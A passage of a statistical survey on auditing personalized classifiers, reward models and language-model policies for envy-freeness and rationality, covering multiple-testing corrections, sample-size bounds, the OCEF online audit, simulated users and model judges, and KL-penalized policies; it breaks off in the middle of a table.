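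Ustun et al. and Suriyakumar et al. both use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For nine tests at an overall level of 10%, the threshold for each is 0.10/9, or about 0.011. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 10%, even if the tests are dependent, as they usually are because all of a group's tests use the same held-out data. Both papers say the correction controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the violations found. The correction's guarantee is stricter than that, because it limits the chance of even one false alarm.

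Group C's p-value of 0.028 is above the corrected threshold, so the developer can't conclude that group C envies group A. That conclusion would have required a split of at least 62 to 38. With 2,000 comparisons in the same proportions, the split would be 240 to 160 and the p-value about 0.00004, which is clear evidence of envy.

If the 4-point gap is real and the models differ in this way on a fifth of comparisons, a test with 500 comparisons has only about a 40% chance of detecting it. The chance rises to about 70% with 1,000 comparisons and 95% with 2,000.

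More groups make the threshold stricter. The 108 tests on the census data would require a p-value below about 0.0009. Giving each of 1,024 groups its own model would require more than a million tests, each with a threshold of about one in ten million.

### Whether to assume envy or its absence

Each of these tests starts from the null hypothesis that the group is at least as well off with its own model, and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong. Ustun and colleagues call this an optimistic viewpoint, and think it is justified because their classifiers produce no envy on the training data.

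The drawback is that a developer with little data will rarely find envy. The 500 comparisons from group C would count as a pass, even though at the corrected level they are consistent with any envy gap from about −0.6 to 8.6 points. Group C might therefore be much better off with group A's model.

Ustun and colleagues mention an inverted test as an alternative. It assumes that the group would do at least as well with another group's model, and rejects that assumption only if there is enough evidence that the group's own model is better. For group C, its own model scored 70% and group B's model scored 69%. Suppose group C's model alone is right on about 50 of the 500 comparisons and group B's model alone on about 45. The inverted p-value is the probability of at least 50 heads in 95 tosses of a fair coin, or about 0.34. The developer has no evidence that group C envies group B, but hasn't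 shown that it doesn't. If the true difference is 1 point and the models keep differing on 19% of comparisons, the developer would need about 3,100 comparisons for an even chance of passing the inverted test at the 10% level.

The inverted test doesn't need a Bonferroni correction if the developer accepts the models only when all nine tests succeed. If any condition is false, its test will succeed by mistake at most 10% of the time, so the developer will wrongly accept the models no more often than that. But the developer will often reject models that meet all nine conditions, because every test has to succeed.

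Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, also put the burden of proof on the developer. They define both rationality and envy-freeness but test only rationality. They start by assuming that at least one group does worse with the personalized model than with the generic one. The alternative is that every group gains at least ε, a minimum that the developer chooses in advance. This leaves out the case where the smallest gain is between zero and ε, which they acknowledge may not be safe to rule out in practice.

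A developer who wants to claim there is no envy should therefore report the range of gaps consistent with the data, not only the number of significant violations. For example, the comparisons between group C's and group B's models rule out envy of more than about 1.5 points with 90% confidence, before any correction for multiple tests. That may be enough if the developer considers smaller gaps unimportant.

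Some of the published formulas have the wrong sign or direction, so it is not safe to copy them into code. Ustun and colleagues state their main test correctly, but the formula for their inverted test compares the other model's error with itself. Suriyakumar and colleagues explain in words that their test assumes the group prefers its own model. The assumption in their formula is

R_g(h₀) − R_g(h_g) ≤ 0,

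where R_g is the error rate for group g, h₀ is the generic model and h_g is the group's own. This means that the generic model makes no more errors than the group's own, which is the reverse. Rejecting it would be evidence that the group benefits from personalization, not that it suffers. One way to check the code is to run it on a made-up group for which the other model is plainly better, and see whether it reports a violation.

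### Many comparisons from the same person

The McNemar test assumes that comparisons are independent. This is often reasonable for classifiers, which usually make one prediction per person, but preference data for language models may contain dozens of comparisons from each person. Someone who always prefers short answers may supply 20 comparisons that all favour the same model, and these are not 20 independent pieces of evidence about the group.

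Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the number of independent observations that such data are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (c − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of comparisons, c is the number from each person, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. Suppose that group C's 500 comparisons came from 25 people, with 20 from each, and that ρ is 0.1. They would be worth about 172 independent comparisons, and the p-value for envy of group A's model would rise from 0.028 to about 0.12.

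A bootstrap test can allow for this by randomly drawing people instead of comparisons, and including all of a person's comparisons each time that person is drawn. But it works poorly with very few people, such as the 21 whom Shashidhar and colleagues studied.

It is better to test on people who supplied no training data than to hold out a share of everyone's comparisons. A group's own model may have learned the habits of the members who supplied its training data, so testing it on more of their comparisons could make it look better for the group than it is. The same problem can arise if many people judge responses to the same few prompts.

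### How much data is enough

The running example already gives some idea of the numbers involved, but several papers derive general bounds. Ustun and colleagues prove that when there is enough training data, a lead on that data is a reliable sign of a lead in the population. Let t_g be the smallest margin by which group g's own classifier beats the generic classifier and every other group's classifier on g's training data. If t_g is positive and

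n_g ≥ [64 ln|H| + 4 ln(2m²/δ)] / t_g²

for every group, then rationality and envy-freeness both hold in the population with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n_g is the number of training examples from group g and |H| is the number of classifiers that training could have chosen from. This margin has the opposite sign to the paper's preference gap.

Suriyakumar and colleagues give separate conditions for rationality and envy-freeness. Their condition for envy-freeness is

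n_g ≥ [4D ln(2n_g/D + 1) + ln(8m/δ)] / t_g²,

where t_g is now the smallest margin over the other groups' models only, and D, like the Natarajan dimension, measures how complex the family of models is. The group size n_g is on both sides, so the developer has to find the smallest value that works by trial and error. The condition for rationality uses the margin over the generic model, and has ln(8/δ) in place of ln(8m/δ).

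Neither bound is any use for a large language model. With a billion parameters of 16 bits each, there are 2 to the power of 16 billion possible models, and the first formula would require about 280 trillion examples per group for a margin of 5 points. The theorems have to allow for the possibility that training picked a model that happens to suit the training data. Held-out data avoid this problem, because they had no influence on the choice of model. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray by chance, it is enough to have

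n_g ≥ 2 ln(m²/δ) / t²

independent held-out cases per group, provided that each group's own model wins all its comparisons by at least t. The size of the model doesn't matter, so this applies to reward models as much as to simple classifiers.

All these amounts are sufficient, but smaller ones might be too. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) extends the work of Monteiro Paes and colleagues and examines how much data any test needs. The proof compares two situations. In the first, each group does as well with its personalized model as with the generic one. In the second, one randomly chosen group does worse by ε with its personalized model, and nothing else changes. If the groups are small, the two situations produce similar data, so any method of telling them apart will often be wrong.

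Cornelis and colleagues define a test's probability of error as the average of its false-alarm rate and its miss rate, so pure guessing scores 50%. For right-or-wrong outcomes and groups of equal size, keeping the error below v in the worst case requires at least

n_min = ln(1 + 4 · 2ᵏ · (1 − 2v)²) / ln(1 + ε²)

people per group, where k is the number of yes-or-no attributes that define the groups. With two attributes and a tolerance of 25%, this is ln 5 / ln(1 + ε²). Detecting a difference of 1 point takes about 16,100 people per group, and detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 645.

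The table compares the four bounds for four groups, with a 10% chance of failure in the first three rows.

| Bound | People per group, 5 points | People per group, 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Ustun and colleagues: enough training data, 1,000 possible classifiers | 186,000 | 4.7 million |
| Suriyakumar and colleagues: enough training data, D = 10 | 169,000 | 5.6 million |
| Hoeffding's inequality: enough held-out data | 4,100 | 102,000 |
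| Cornelis and colleagues: minimum for any test, 25% error | 645 | 16,100 |

The last row is a worst case in which, for every person, exactly one of the two models is right. Models usually agree much more often. If they differ on only a share q of people, the general theorem of Cornelis and colleagues gives the same formula with ε²/q in place of ε². With q = 0.2, as for group C's and group A's models, the minimum for a 1-point difference falls from about 16,100 to about 3,200, and the minimum for a 4-point difference falls from about 1,000 to about 200. Exceeding the minimum doesn't make a test reliable. With 500 comparisons and a strict limit on false alarms, the developer would still miss group C's envy more than half the time.

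The minimum number of people needed per group grows slowly with the number of attributes, but the total grows fast. With ten attributes, and so 1,024 groups, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 2,800 people per group in the worst case, or 2.8 million altogether. Unequal group sizes make testing harder, because harm is most likely to go undetected in the smallest group.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that even with data on all 8 billion people on Earth, no test can reliably confirm a 1-point gain for every group if the model uses 19 or more yes-or-no attributes. With 50,000 people, they put the maximum at three attributes. These figures need adjustment because the harmed group in their proof loses 2ε, not ε, so the results concern a difference of 2 points. The proof also adds the two error rates, although the paper defines the probability of error as their average, so a stated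 error of 50% is really 25%. Cornelis and colleagues, whose main formula avoids both problems, find that testing for a 1-point gain already becomes unreliable at 17 attributes.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb that the number of people per group should exceed the number of groups, though at one point they state it the wrong way round. Their formula doesn't support the rule. With 18 attributes, there are about 262,000 groups of 30,500 people each, which breaks the rule, but the formula gives a minimum error of only 13%. With eight groups, nine people per group would satisfy the rule, but the formula requires more than 1,700.

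### What carries over to envy

Cornelis and colleagues derive their minimum for comparing each group's own model with the generic one. Their proof depends only on how the difference between two models varies from person to person, so it should also work for comparing each group's own model with one other group's model. A full check for envy compares each group's model with all the others, which can't be easier than comparing it with one. The same numbers are therefore a reasonable minimum for envy, but the true requirement may be higher.

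The two kinds of test can still differ in how much data they need. Models built for two different groups probably disagree with each other more often than either does with the generic model, which was trained partly on the same people. More disagreement makes the measured gap noisier, so detecting a gap of a given size would take more data. But the gaps may also be larger, which would make them easier to detect.

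For a continuous measure such as expected reward, the number of people needed depends on how much the difference between the models varies from person to person. If these differences follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, testing four groups with an error of 25% takes at least σ²/ε² × ln 5 people per group, where ε is the average difference to be detected. If σ is 1, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least 161 people, and detecting one of 0.02 takes about 4,000. These figures allow only for sampling error, not for flaws in the reward model.

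### Two real audits

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared a personalized classifier with a generic one on census data, using a separate set of 24,720 people for the audit. Personalization reduced the overall error rate from 19.5% to 19.3%, but it raised the rate for a group of 667 non-White men from 21.6% to 24.4%. It also raised the rate for a group of 248 non-White women by 1.2 percentage points, or about three more wrong predictions. A difference of three people could easily be chance, and correcting for testing several groups would make it even harder to rule chance out.

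Cornelis and colleagues report a case in which the test could not be made reliable. They used records of intensive-care patients to predict whether a hospital stay would last more than three days, and compared a generic neural network with one that also used age and race. Age and race each had two values, which gave four groups. They wanted to confirm that accuracy rose by at least 0.2 points for every group, with a 25% tolerance for error.

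| Group | Patients in the test set | Gain in accuracy from personalization |
|---|---|---|
| White, over 45 | 8,443 | 0.63 points |
| White, 18 to 45 | 1,146 | 0.44 points |
| Non-White, over 45 | 3,052 | −0.26 points |
| Non-White, 18 to 45 | 696 | −2.16 points |

Accuracy rose by 0.26 points overall but fell for both non-White groups. Cornelis and colleagues calculate that any test for a 0.2-point gain on these data would have a worst-case error above 40%, which is not much better than guessing. A reliable test would need about 402,000 patients in each group, according to their formula for groups of equal size. They conclude that a hospital would probably keep the generic classifier.

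The data can still help detect larger harms. The personalized model made 15 more errors than the generic one on the 696 younger non-White patients. If the personalized model alone was wrong about 30 of them and the generic model alone was wrong about 15, the one-sided p-value for harm is about 0.02, which is below the corrected threshold of 0.025 for four tests. If those counts were 65 and 50, the p-value is about 0.10 and the evidence is weak. Cornelis and colleagues point out that anyone looking for harm should reverse the direction of their test.

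They also predicted the length of stay as a number. For this task, they found no barrier to testing accuracy, and accepted that personalization helped every group because the smallest gain, 0.0021 on their scale, exceeded the threshold of 0.002. This conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because their calculation gives only the lowest error that a test could have, and the test they used could have a much higher one.

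The calculation is also too lenient for this kind of data. They modelled the individual gains with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, and their formula for it uses a loose approximation. If the distribution's scale were 0.1, the formula would require only 80 patients per group for a gain of 0.002. Their general theorem, applied to the same distribution without the approximation, would require about 4,050, and the smallest group had 717.

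## Testing by letting groups try each other's models

Held-out comparisons are much less useful for testing policies than for testing reward models. Group C's stored ratings record what its members thought of their own model's answers. Group A's model would answer the same questions differently, and nobody in group C has seen those answers. The developer has to show them to members of group C or predict how those members would react.

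### Why stored ratings are not enough

One way to predict their reactions is to reuse the stored ratings, giving more weight to answers that group A's model would have been more likely to write. If group C's model wrote answer y to prompt x, its rating gets the weight

π_A(y | x) / π_C(y | x),

where π_A and π_C are the two groups' policies. The weighted average then estimates how well group A's model would serve group C. This can work for a system that picks one of ten advertisements, as long as it sometimes shows each of them. It rarely works for text. Suppose group A's model writes an answer of 200 tokens, and gives each token a probability 5% higher than group C's model would. The whole answer is then 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, times more likely to come from group A's model, so group C's stored answers will include very few like it.

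Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried this with five policies and 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models' answers. Reweighting put pairs of policies in the right order 38% of the time, or 47% with a method that stabilises the weights, while random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Generating new answers and having a calibrated model judge score them was right 94% of the time on average. The reference scores came from GPT-5, so the experiment doesn't show how well either method predicts people's preferences.

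Recommender systems have a similar problem. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that measures of envy often use predicted preferences, which may not match what users want. It suggests live testing as a complement.

### An audit for recommender systems

Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues designed a live test in *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*. Each user has their own policy, which sets the probability of recommending each item. At each step, the auditor shows a user either their normal recommendation or one that another user would have received in the same context, such as after the same song. The user's reaction gives a reward between 0 and 1, for example 1 for playing the recommended song and 0 for skipping it.

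This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler learns which slot machines pay best by playing them. Here, each other user's policy is a machine with an unknown average reward μₖ for the audited user. The user's own policy has an unknown average reward μ₀, so μₖ − μ₀ is the envy gap. The algorithm, called OCEF (Online Certification of Envy-Freeness), needs a tolerance ε and works like this:

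1. Start with a list of all the other policies to be compared.
2. Pick a policy from the list, for example at random, and show the user its recommendation. Show the normal recommendation instead if the estimate of μ₀ is less precise than the best estimate for a listed policy, or if the recommendation could break the rule on user experience described below.
3. Record the reward and update the confidence interval for the policy that produced it.
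4. Remove any policy whose upper limit is no higher than the lower limit for μ₀ plus ε.
5. Stop with a finding of envy if any policy's lower limit is above the upper limit for μ₀. Stop with a finding of no envy beyond ε if the list is empty. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

OCEF checks its confidence intervals after every recommendation. With so many checks, ordinary 95% intervals would be wrong too often, so OCEF uses wider ones that, with high probability, are all correct at once. The auditor chooses δ, the largest acceptable probability of error.

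If the true gap is between 0 and ε, both findings are correct, because there is envy but it is within the tolerance. This overlap guarantees that the audit ends, whereas with a single dividing line, a gap exactly on the line could keep the audit running forever.

### Protecting users during the audit

Most other people's policies will probably suit a user less well than their own, so the audit could make the service worse. OCEF therefore requires the policies used so far to have an average value of at least

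(1 − α) μ₀

at every step, where the auditor chooses α. Suppose that a user likes 60% of their normal recommendations and 30% of those from other policies. With α = 0.05, the average must stay at or above 57%, so at most one recommendation in ten can come from another policy. OCEF doesn't know the true averages, so it uses a low estimate for the other policies and a high estimate for the user's own. It gives normal recommendations until it can safely try another policy.

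Do and colleagues prove limits on how long the audit takes and how much reward the user loses. Let

ηₖ = max(μₖ − μ₀, μ₀ + ε − μₖ),

which measures how easy it is to reach a finding about policy k. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of recommendations is at most about

Σ 1 / [ηₖ · min(αμ₀, ηₖ)],

and the total loss is at most about

Σ (μ₀ − μₖ) / ηₖ², summed over the policies that are worse than the user's own.

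With ε = 0.05, a policy that is 0.30 worse than the user's own has ηₖ = 0.35, and one that is 0.05 worse has ηₖ = 0.10. If the rule on user experience is loose, rejecting the second policy takes about 12 times as many recommendations as rejecting the first. The hardest case is a policy that is better by exactly ε/2, for which ηₖ is 0.025. A strict rule lengthens the audit further, because αμ₀ replaces ηₖ in the formula when αμ₀ is the smaller of the two.

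Do and colleagues first tested OCEF on four artificial problems, each with the user's own policy and nine others, using ε = δ = 0.05. The audit took longest in the problem with values of 0.6 and 0.3, as in the example above, because the rule allowed so few trials of other policies. In the other three, the audit was shortest with a moderately strict rule. This rule led to more recommendations from the user's own policy, which made the estimate of μ₀ more precise and so helped with every comparison. In one problem, where the user's own policy had a value of 0.3 and another policy had a value of 0.6, the audit improved the user's recommendations on average.

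They then used data on films from MovieLens and music from Last.fm, with about 2,000 users and 2,500 items each. A statistical model filled in the missing preferences. The researchers treated the results as users' true tastes and simulated their reactions, so no real users took part in the audits. One recommender chose items fairly randomly, so users got similar recommendations and there was no envy. Another followed its predictions more closely and created envy. Again, the audit made recommendations somewhat worse for users when there was no envy and better for envious users when there was.

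The same data show how an envy audit differs from a check for equal satisfaction. Pushing Last.fm users towards equal satisfaction lowered their total satisfaction from 1,726 to 1,552 and left 61% envying someone by more than 0.05. On MovieLens, the total fell from 1,761 to 1,671 and 13% were envious. Giving each user their best recommendations created no envy on either dataset.

### Auditing a sample of users

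With 2,000 users, checking each user's policy against everyone else's would take about 4 million comparisons. Do and colleagues therefore propose a weaker requirement. A user counts as envious only if more than a fraction γ of other users' policies would be better for them by more than ε. The system passes if at most a fraction λ of users are envious.

The auditor then needs to test only

M = ln(3/δ) / λ users, each against K = ln(3M/δ) / ln(1/(1 − γ)) policies,

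rounding both numbers up. With δ = 0.05 and λ = γ = 0.1, as in the film and music experiments, this means 41 users and 75 policies for each, or 3,075 comparisons. Neither number depends on how many users the system has.

The weaker requirement could also apply to a system with 1,024 groups, but up to 102 of them could then be envious, and those might be the smallest or worst-served ones. With 5 or 20 groups, sampling doesn't reduce the number of tests, because there are fewer than 75 other models to test.

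### From individual users to groups

In an appendix, Do and colleagues extend the definition of envy to groups. They average the policies of everyone in group h, then average how well the result would serve each member of group g. If h's members have very different policies, the average may not resemble any real person's policy, so they restrict the definition to groups whose members are alike. Suppose that within each group, any two members' policies differ by at most d, summed over all items, and their preferences do too. Do and colleagues state that if no group envies another by more than ε, no individual envies another by more than ε + 4d. With ε = 0.05 and d = 0.02, the limit for individuals is 0.13.

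Group-specific language models avoid the problem of averaging policies, because all members of a group share one policy. Members can still differ in their preferences and in the questions they ask. Suppose that half of group C's members ask only about law and half only about medicine. Group C's model is good at law and poor at medicine, and group A's model is the reverse. Group C has no envy on average, but the half who ask about medicine would be much better off with group A's model, even if all the members have identical tastes. The stated result therefore needs the further condition that members use the system in similar contexts.

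### Running the audit on language models

For language models, the other groups' models would take the place of other users' policies. A developer could run OCEF inside its product by occasionally answering a member of group C with group A's model and asking for a rating. Suppose that members like each of the other models' answers 5 percentage points less often than their own model's, and that the tolerance is 5 points. By a rough calculation from OCEF's confidence intervals, the audit would need about 65,000 rated answers per group for 5 groups and 330,000 per group for 20, with 95% confidence overall and a loose rule on user experience. At 10,000 ratings per group per day, that would take about a week for 5 groups and a month for 20. The guaranteed upper limits on the number of ratings are several times higher.

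The models might change during the audit. OCEF assumes that policies and preferences stay fixed, which Do and colleagues consider reasonable if significant changes take weeks. A developer that updates its models every month might finish auditing 5 groups between updates, but not 20.

Alternatively, the developer could recruit members of each group and show them two models' answers side by side. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) did this in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, a study for Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. In the study, 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compared 28 models in conversations on topics they chose. Both models in each comparison received the same messages, and participants didn't know which models they were using. Each of 22 demographic groups supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. One Mistral model ranked first among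 Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over.

None of the 28 models belonged to a particular group, so this was not a test for envy, but the same method could be used for one. Ordinary users would be unaffected, since only paid volunteers would see another group's model. However, the volunteers' conversations might differ from ordinary use, and sending every message to both models means that neither conversation develops quite as it would have alone.

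Letting groups try each other's models could also compromise privacy. Do and colleagues leave the auditor to check that showing one user another's recommendations is safe. A language model fine-tuned on a small group's conversations might repeat personal details from them to outsiders. Even without such details, its answers could reveal the group's political or religious views. Hiding the models' names would make the judgments fairer but wouldn't prevent either problem. The developer would have to check for leaks before letting other groups use the model.

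### The cost for 5 and 20 groups

Petrova and colleagues paid £9 an hour, and the median task took about 15 minutes, so each comparison cost about £2.25. The estimates below use this price and assume that every comparison comes from a different person. The test should have an 80% chance of detecting envy if members choose another model's answers 55% of the time. A Bonferroni correction keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 10%.

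| | 5 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of own model and other model | 20 | 380 |
| Comparisons per pair | 1,165 | 1,853 |
| Comparisons per group | 4,660 | 35,200 |
| Total comparisons | 23,300 | 704,000 |
| Payments to participants | £52,000 | £1.6 million |
| Pairs to test again if one model changes | 8 | 38 |

Quadrupling the number of groups means the test needs about 30 times as many comparisons, mostly because there are 19 times as many pairs of groups. Detecting a choice rate of 52.5% instead of 55% would take about four times as many comparisons. Ties would add roughly a tenth, since participants called about 10% of overall comparisons a tie. A small group might not have 35,200 members willing to take part.

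Generating the answers costs much less. The median conversation had six turns, so each comparison needs about 12 responses. At 500 tokens per response and an assumed price of £10 per million tokens, the total is about £1,400 for 5 groups and £42,000 for 20.

### Simulated members and model judges

A language model can judge answers for far less than £2.25, so a developer might tell one to respond as a member of group C. Recent studies suggest this is unreliable. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 models with 971 people who had rated texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. Telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black person made their ratings less like those of Black raters, especially for offensiveness. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the texts 0.052 more offensive than average, but the instruction raised the models'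 ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet telling the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found similar exaggeration in four models answering survey questions. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. The models made differences between groups two to four times too large. They were much better at reproducing the spread of answers in the whole population, so a good overall match doesn't show that a model can represent each group.

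Such exaggeration could hide envy. A group's own model has probably learned what distinguishes the group from others, so a simulated member with exaggerated group traits would like that model more than real members do. If the simulation gets the group's tastes wrong, it could also show envy that real members don't feel. Neither study found that larger models solved the problem.

Simulating particular people has had mixed results. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people's workplace preferences with those of their "digital twins", models that imitate specific individuals. In the first phase, the averages matched for only one of eight preferences, flexibility. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to eight of a person's past judgments, sometimes with the person's spoken explanations. This improved predictions of the person's other judgments by up to 9.9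 percentage points over a model without this information, and the explanations helped most. The method still requires real judgments from every person it simulates.

Conversations add another difficulty, because a simulated user has to ask questions as well as judge answers. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), AI agents completed 45.2% of tasks with American participants, and estimates of the success rate from simulated users were off by about 15 points on average. The estimates were too low for the hardest tasks and too high for moderately difficult ones.

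Model judges have biases unrelated to any group's preferences. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four model families favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. This bias matters less if all the groups' models come from the same base model. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed 55.4% of the judges' decisions, so a developer should at least test both orders.

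Collecting more simulated answers doesn't remove these errors. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a question to which 40% of people would say yes but 60% of simulated people do. With 18 or more simulated answers, the confidence interval is too narrow to include the true 40%. The paper proposes choosing the number of simulated answers by checking the resulting intervals against human answers to similar questions. An envy test would need such human answers from every group, since a model may imitate some groups better than others.

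### Combining judges with real ratings

A safer approach is to have the judge score many answers, ask members to rate a random sample of them, and use the difference between their ratings and the judge's to correct the judge's average. Landesberg and Narayan tested this with GPT-5 in place of people. They ranked policies correctly 99% of the time with GPT-5's scores for 5% of answers, at one-fourteenth of the cost. But GPT-5 may be easier for another model to predict than people are, and one of the five policies was deliberately unhelpful. They recommend checking the correction for each policy and group of users, which for envy means every cell of the cross-group table.

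The members who supply ratings may also be unrepresentative of their group. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) combines simulated ratings with human ones to correct for this. One statistical model predicts human ratings, and another reweights the people and answers in the sample to match the target population. The estimate is valid if either model is good enough. In tests on partly or fully simulated data, the method gave reliable confidence intervals where simulated ratings alone did not. It assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same answer similarly in the sample and in the target population.

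A judge saves more the better it predicts members' choices. If its assessments cost almost nothing, it reduces the number of human comparisons needed by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between its choices and the members'. When each answer wins about half the time, a judge that agrees with members in 75% of cases has a correlation of 0.5 and saves a quarter of the comparisons. The payments in the table would then fall to £39,000 for 5 groups and £1.2 million for 20. With 90% agreement, they would fall to £19,000 and £570,000.

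A developer who mainly wants to find envy could instead use the judge to pick the most promising other model for each group, and test only that model with real members. With 20 groups, this takes 20 tests instead of 380 and costs about £52,000. A clear preference for the other model would be good evidence of envy. If a group didn't prefer it, the developer would still have no direct evidence about the remaining 18 models.

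## When training a separate model for each group rules out envy

Testing 20 groups' policies with real members could cost more than a million pounds, so it would help to know in advance that no group can envy another. Under some conditions, the way the developer chooses the models guarantees this.

Suppose that the developer has a set of models, any of which it could give to any group, and gives each group the one that serves it best. Group B's model is in the set, so it was also available to group A. If it served group A better than A's own model does, the developer would have given it to group A. In symbols,

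V(g, h) ≤ max V(g, m) = V(g, g) for all groups g and h,

where the maximum is over every model m in the set. No envy gap can be positive, whatever the groups want and however much they disagree. If the generic model is in the set too, the same reasoning gives rationality.

The set can differ between groups. Group A can't envy group B as long as A's set includes B's model. So if A's set contains all of B's set, A never envies B, though B may envy A. Training can also be imperfect. If group A's model falls short of the best in its set by at most η, A's envy gap towards any such group is at most η. These results hold only if the developer chooses the models by the same standard that the groups use to judge them.

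### Classifiers that make the fewest possible errors

Ustun and colleagues use this argument for decoupled classifiers. It rules out envy on the training data if each group's classifier makes the fewest errors on that group's data of any rule in a shared family, such as linear rules. If the pooled classifier comes from the same family, rationality also holds on the training data. Envy-freeness and rationality may still fail on new cases if a group has too little data or the family fits it poorly.

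The guarantee also requires the developer to minimise the number of errors directly. Most training methods instead minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother quantity that is easier to compute. Zafar and colleagues' method does this, and Ustun and colleagues found that the resulting classifiers could violate both conditions even on the training data. Ustun and colleagues used integer programming to minimise the number of errors, which is practical for small linear classifiers but not for language models.

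Reward models have the same problem, because developers train them with the logistic loss and may then compare them by accuracy. In a made-up example, a reward model scores each answer as w times its number of paragraphs, and training can adjust only w. Group A supplied ten comparisons. Its members chose an answer that was one paragraph longer in six of them and an answer that was five paragraphs shorter in the other four. The logistic loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and a positive w would make the model confidently wrong about the last four. Training therefore sets w to about −0.31, which gets four of the ten comparisons right. If group B likes long answers, its reward model has a positive w and gets six of group A's comparisons right. Group A then envies group B by 20 points of accuracy on A's training data, even though training minimized the loss for both groups.

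### Recommendations with a shared constraint

A recommender that gives each user their best possible recommendations is envy-free by the same argument, but many recommenders also have to be fair to the people who supply the items. In *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, Do and colleagues examine whether a recommender remains envy-free under two such fairness constraints. Both constraints fix how often the recommender shows each category of item to a user.

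Parity of exposure requires a category's share of the recommendations to equal its share of the items. This rule is the same for every user, so the recommendations one user gets would be permitted for any other. Do and colleagues prove that the best recommendations under this rule are envy-free.

Equity of exposure makes each category's share of exposure proportional to how much that user values its items. The permitted recommendations can therefore differ between users, so the proof of envy-freeness no longer works. Do and colleagues give an example in which two users envy each other. In it, items 1 and 2 form one category, and items 3 and 4 form the other.

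| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to user 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Value to user 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| How often user 1 gets it | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| How often user 2 gets it | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

For user 1, the first category is worth 1 in total and the second 1.5, so the second gets 60% of the recommendations. The recommender gives that whole share to item 3, the better of the category's two items. User 1 gets an average value of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88, but would get 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 from user 2's recommendations. User 2's figures are the same. Item 4 is never recommended, but it causes most of user 1's envy because its value increases the share of a category that doesn't contain user 1's favourite item.

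Under parity of exposure, both users would see item 1 half the time and item 3 half the time, which is worth 0.9 to each user. In this example, both users do better under the constraint that ignores their tastes than under the one that takes them into account.

Liking more things can also be a disadvantage under equity of exposure. Suppose a user values one item at 1 and an item from another category at 0.5. The recommender must show the second item a third of the time, which gives the user an average value of 0.83. Another user who likes only the first item gets it every time, and the first user would prefer those recommendations. Do and colleagues show that this kind of envy disappears if each user likes items from only one category.

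The same distinction should apply to language models. If every group's model has to refuse the same dangerous requests, the groups still choose from the same set of models. But if the law in one country forbids models from giving medical advice, users there may envy users in a country that allows it.

A rule worded the same for every group can still allow different models for different groups. Suppose each group's model may write up to 500 tokens per answer on average, measured on that group's own questions. Group B asks mostly simple questions, so its model can give long answers to the occasional hard one and stay within the limit. Group A asks mostly hard questions and might prefer group B's model, but that model would exceed the limit on A's questions. The constraint in Do and colleagues' proof avoids this problem because it applies separately in every context.

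### Policies with the same starting model and penalty

The policy that maximises the average reward minus the penalty β · KL(π, π₀) has a simple formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used to develop a method that trains policies directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. For a single prompt, the formula is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

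where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy starts from the probability that the starting model gives each response, raises it more for responses with higher rewards, and rescales the results.

To prove this, take logarithms and rearrange to get r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy π,

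Σ π(y) r(y) − β · KL(π, π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π\*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only if π and π\* are the same, so π\* is the only best policy. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing a model's responses as it writes them, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for maximising under a constraint.

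The equation also gives the exact envy gap when a group's measure includes its penalty. If π_g is group g's best policy and π_h is another group's policy, moving from π_g to π_h changes g's penalized reward by

−β · KL(π_h, π_g).

This is never positive, so no group envies another by this measure. If all the groups have the same starting model and the same β, a policy has the same penalty for every group. But users receive only the responses, not the penalty, so there can still be envy when it is measured by expected reward alone.

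Suppose groups A and B both value response a at 1 and response b at 0, and the starting model gives each response probability one half. The developer sets β to 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. Group A's policy gives response a with probability e / (e + 1) = 0.731, and group B's gives it with probability e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) = 0.982.

| | Group A's policy | Group B's policy |
|---|---|---|
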